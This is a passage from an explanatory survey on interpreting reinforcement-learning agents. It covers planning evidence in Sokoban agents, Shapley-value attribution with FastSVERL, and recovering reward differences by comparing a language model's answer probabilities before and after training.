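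It is uncertain how far these methods extend beyond Sokoban. The DRC's layers have the same layout as the board, which makes it easy to guess where the network holds information about a square. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a DRC agent that plays a small version of Pacman, and in a Sokoban agent with a different type of network. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Researchers must also decide in advance which facts to look for or, as with the path channels, recognise them by eye.

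### Crediting the current inputs

Feature attribution estimates how much each part of the current input contributed to an output. Saliency maps are one example. A more formal approach uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing winnings among cooperating players. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature becomes known, across every possible order of revealing the features.

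In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) apply this to three outputs: the probability of an action, the return the agent actually obtains, and the return that a value estimate predicts. Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the output for every subset of features, and 20 features have more than a million subsets. Their method, FastSVERL, trains one network to estimate the outputs when some features are unknown and another to estimate the Shapley values.

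When two features always occur together, Shapley values can give credit to one that the agent ignores. Suppose an agent in a game like CoinRun moves right with probability 0.9 near the end wall and 0.5 elsewhere, and spends half its time in each place. Its average probability of moving right is 0.7. If the coin is always beside the wall, learning that either one is near raises the expected probability to 0.9. The coin and the wall therefore each get a Shapley value of 0.1, half of the 0.2 increase, even if the policy responds only to the wall.

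This kind of attribution identifies the inputs behind a choice but doesn't recover the lost training content. A classification that Saulières describes puts feature importance in a separate category from methods that show the past experiences behind an agent's behaviour. At the fork, attribution could show that the robot's position determines its choice, but not that the short route has stairs or that the robot once fell down them.

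### Comparing a language model before and after training

Language models allow another kind of comparison, because reinforcement learning usually starts from a model that can already write. Someone who has both versions can see which answers became more likely. Developers often add a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the original model. If training reached the exact optimum of this objective, the new probability of answer *y* to prompt *x* would be proportional to

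π_before(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β )

The difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt is then β times the difference between the logarithms of their growth factors. Suppose β is 0.1, an answer that mentions goblins rises from 1 to 4 per cent, and a plain answer falls from 10 to 8 per cent. Their growth factors are 4 and 0.8, so the goblin answer's reward was 0.1 × (ln 4 − ln 0.8) ≈ 0.16 higher. As with a Boltzmann policy, adding the same reward to every answer to a prompt does not change their probabilities, so that part of the reward cannot be recovered.

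Real training rarely reaches that optimum, and habits can spread to prompts where they were never rewarded. OpenAI concluded that ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins had spread this way, from the Nerdy personality to ordinary conversations. Someone who applied the formula to those conversations would infer a reward for mentioning goblins, even though the Nerdy reward never applied there.
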